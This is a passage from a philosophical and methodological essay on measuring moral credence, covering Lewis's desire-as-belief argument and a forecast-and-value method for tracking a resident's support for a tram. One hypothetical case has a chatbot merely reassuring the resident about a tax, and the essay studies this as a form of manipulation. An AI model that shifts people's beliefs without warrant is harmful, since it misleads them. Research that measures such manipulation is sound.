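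Michael Smith raised a problem for this view in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation* (2002). He argued that moral judgments vary in three ways: how confident a person is (certitude), how much she thinks is at stake (importance), and how well her confidence would survive new information (robustness). Desires and feelings of approval seem to vary in only two ways, strength and stability over time.

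Stability might account for robustness, but strength can't account for both certitude and importance. Suppose one resident is 95% sure that the tram would be slightly better than more buses, and another is 60% sure that it would be far better. The first approves more strongly if strength of approval means certitude, but the second does if it means importance.

James Lenman and Michael Ridge have each replied that an expressivist can treat certitude as an ordinary credence about what an idealised adviser, such as a wiser version of oneself, would approve of. The resident could then be 60% sure that her wiser self would support the tram. Krister Bykvist and Jonas Olson object that, on this account, a person cannot doubt the most basic thing, that what the adviser approves of is right.

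Andrew Sepielli offers a different reply. On his view, to think an action wrong is to favour blaming people for it. How strongly a person favours blame is her certitude, and how much blame she favours is the importance she gives the wrong. This separates the two quantities, but Sepielli still has to explain why the strength of favouring should obey the rules of probability. The Dutch book argument is little help, because nobody can settle a bet on B.

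Philosophers on both sides accept that people can be confident about small matters and doubtful about large ones, so the researcher can run a survey without settling their dispute. The researcher can ask the resident how sure she is of B, how much it would matter if the city chose wrongly, and how easily a good counterargument could change her mind.

### Lewis on desire as belief

Even if the resident has a credence in B, that credence may not also measure how much she wants the tram. David Lewis argued in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that standard decision theory rules out equating the two.

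To simplify, let an outcome be worth 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't. Write T for "the city builds the tram" and G for "it would be good if the city built the tram". The proposal is that the value the resident places on T always equals her credence in G:

V(T) = P(G)

In decision theory, V(T) depends only on the possibilities in which the city builds the tram, weighted by their probability given T. Learning that T is true therefore can't change V(T). If the proposal is right, learning T can't change her credence in G either.

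But the proposal sometimes requires V(T) to change when she learns T. Suppose she gives T and G a credence of 0.5 each and considers them independent, so that each of the four combinations of true and false has a probability of 0.25. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of the two is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Her credence in G is now 2/3, but if she then learned T, it would fall to 1/2. The proposal therefore requires V(T) to fall from 2/3 to 1/2 when she learns T, while decision theory requires it to stay the same.

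Huw Price suggested the best-known repair in 1989, which is to make V(T) equal her credence in G on the supposition that T is true. In the example this is 1/2 before the friend speaks, afterwards, and once she learns T, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis replied in 1996 that the repair amounts to saying that everyone necessarily desires certain outcomes, and that it doesn't turn desires into beliefs about what is good. Other philosophers reject parts of the decision theory Lewis used.

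Lewis's argument leaves open whether people have credences in moral claims, but it is a reason not to use one number to measure both the resident's confidence in B and her desire for the tram. Price's repair also suggests a better survey question: "Suppose the city builds the line. How confident are you that this will turn out to have been good?"

### Splitting a policy into forecasts and values

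A researcher can avoid many of these difficulties by asking what the tram will do and, separately, how much the resident cares. She could proceed as follows:

1. She collects the consequences that residents consider important and turns each into a forecast with a threshold and a date.
2. She elicits a credence in each forecast before and after the conversation, on the supposition that the city builds the line, and pays for accuracy.
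3. She asks how much each consequence matters, for example what yearly tax the resident would accept in return for 10% less traffic.
4. She asks how far the resident supports the line overall.

The expectancy-value formula then connects the answers by multiplying each credence by its value and adding the results. Suppose the chatbot shows the resident sound evidence about traffic but merely reassures her about the tax.

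| Consequence | Credence before | Credence after | Warranted credence | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic falls by at least 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | +2 | +2.4 |
| The local tax rises | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | −1 | −1 |

Her attitude rises by 0.9, from 0.2 to 1.1. Her better-informed view of traffic accounts for 0.5 of the increase, and her unwarranted optimism about the tax accounts for 0.1. Caring more about traffic adds 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 arises because the consequence she now values more also seems more probable to her. If manipulation were defined as excess belief change, the definition would apply only to the tax forecast among the changes in the table.

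Measuring the values also requires honest answers, and people often overstate what they would pay when the question is hypothetical. The truth serum fits better here than it did for statement C, because the researcher wants to know which answer is true of the resident and doesn't need a probability. Weaver and Prelec found that it removed this kind of exaggeration from judgments about contributing to a public good.

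Even a careful list of consequences leaves some out. If the resident's measured support rises by 1.5 while the formula predicts 0.9, the difference may come from a consequence that the researcher didn't ask about. It would help to let residents name the consequences themselves, as Liu, Velez and Clifford did with focal beliefs. But some reasons aren't consequences. The resident may support the line because the council promised it to a poor district, or oppose it because the council ignored a referendum. The formula also assumes that consequences add up, but less traffic may be worth little to someone who expects to move away.

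To judge the tram, the resident needs to compare traffic with and without it, but the city will observe only one of the two. If she gives a 10% fall in traffic a credence of 0.5 with the tram and 0.4 without it, the tram adds only 0.1. The researcher can pay her for the forecast whose condition is met and cancel the other, but her forecast for the tram then describes traffic if the city chooses to build, which can differ from the effect of building. If the city would build only during an economic boom, and a boom fills the roads, she could honestly give a low probability of less traffic with the tram while being sure that the tram itself reduces traffic.

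Asking about consequences may also change the attitude itself, since a resident who had never thought about the tax will now take it into account. The researcher can check this as she would with probability questions asked beforehand, by giving the detailed questions to only a random half of the participants. But she can't assume that the credences came before the attitude. If Malka and Adelman are right, a resident who has grown fond of the tram may adjust her forecasts to match, and the table would then wrongly show her forecasts as the cause of a change that came from her fondness.
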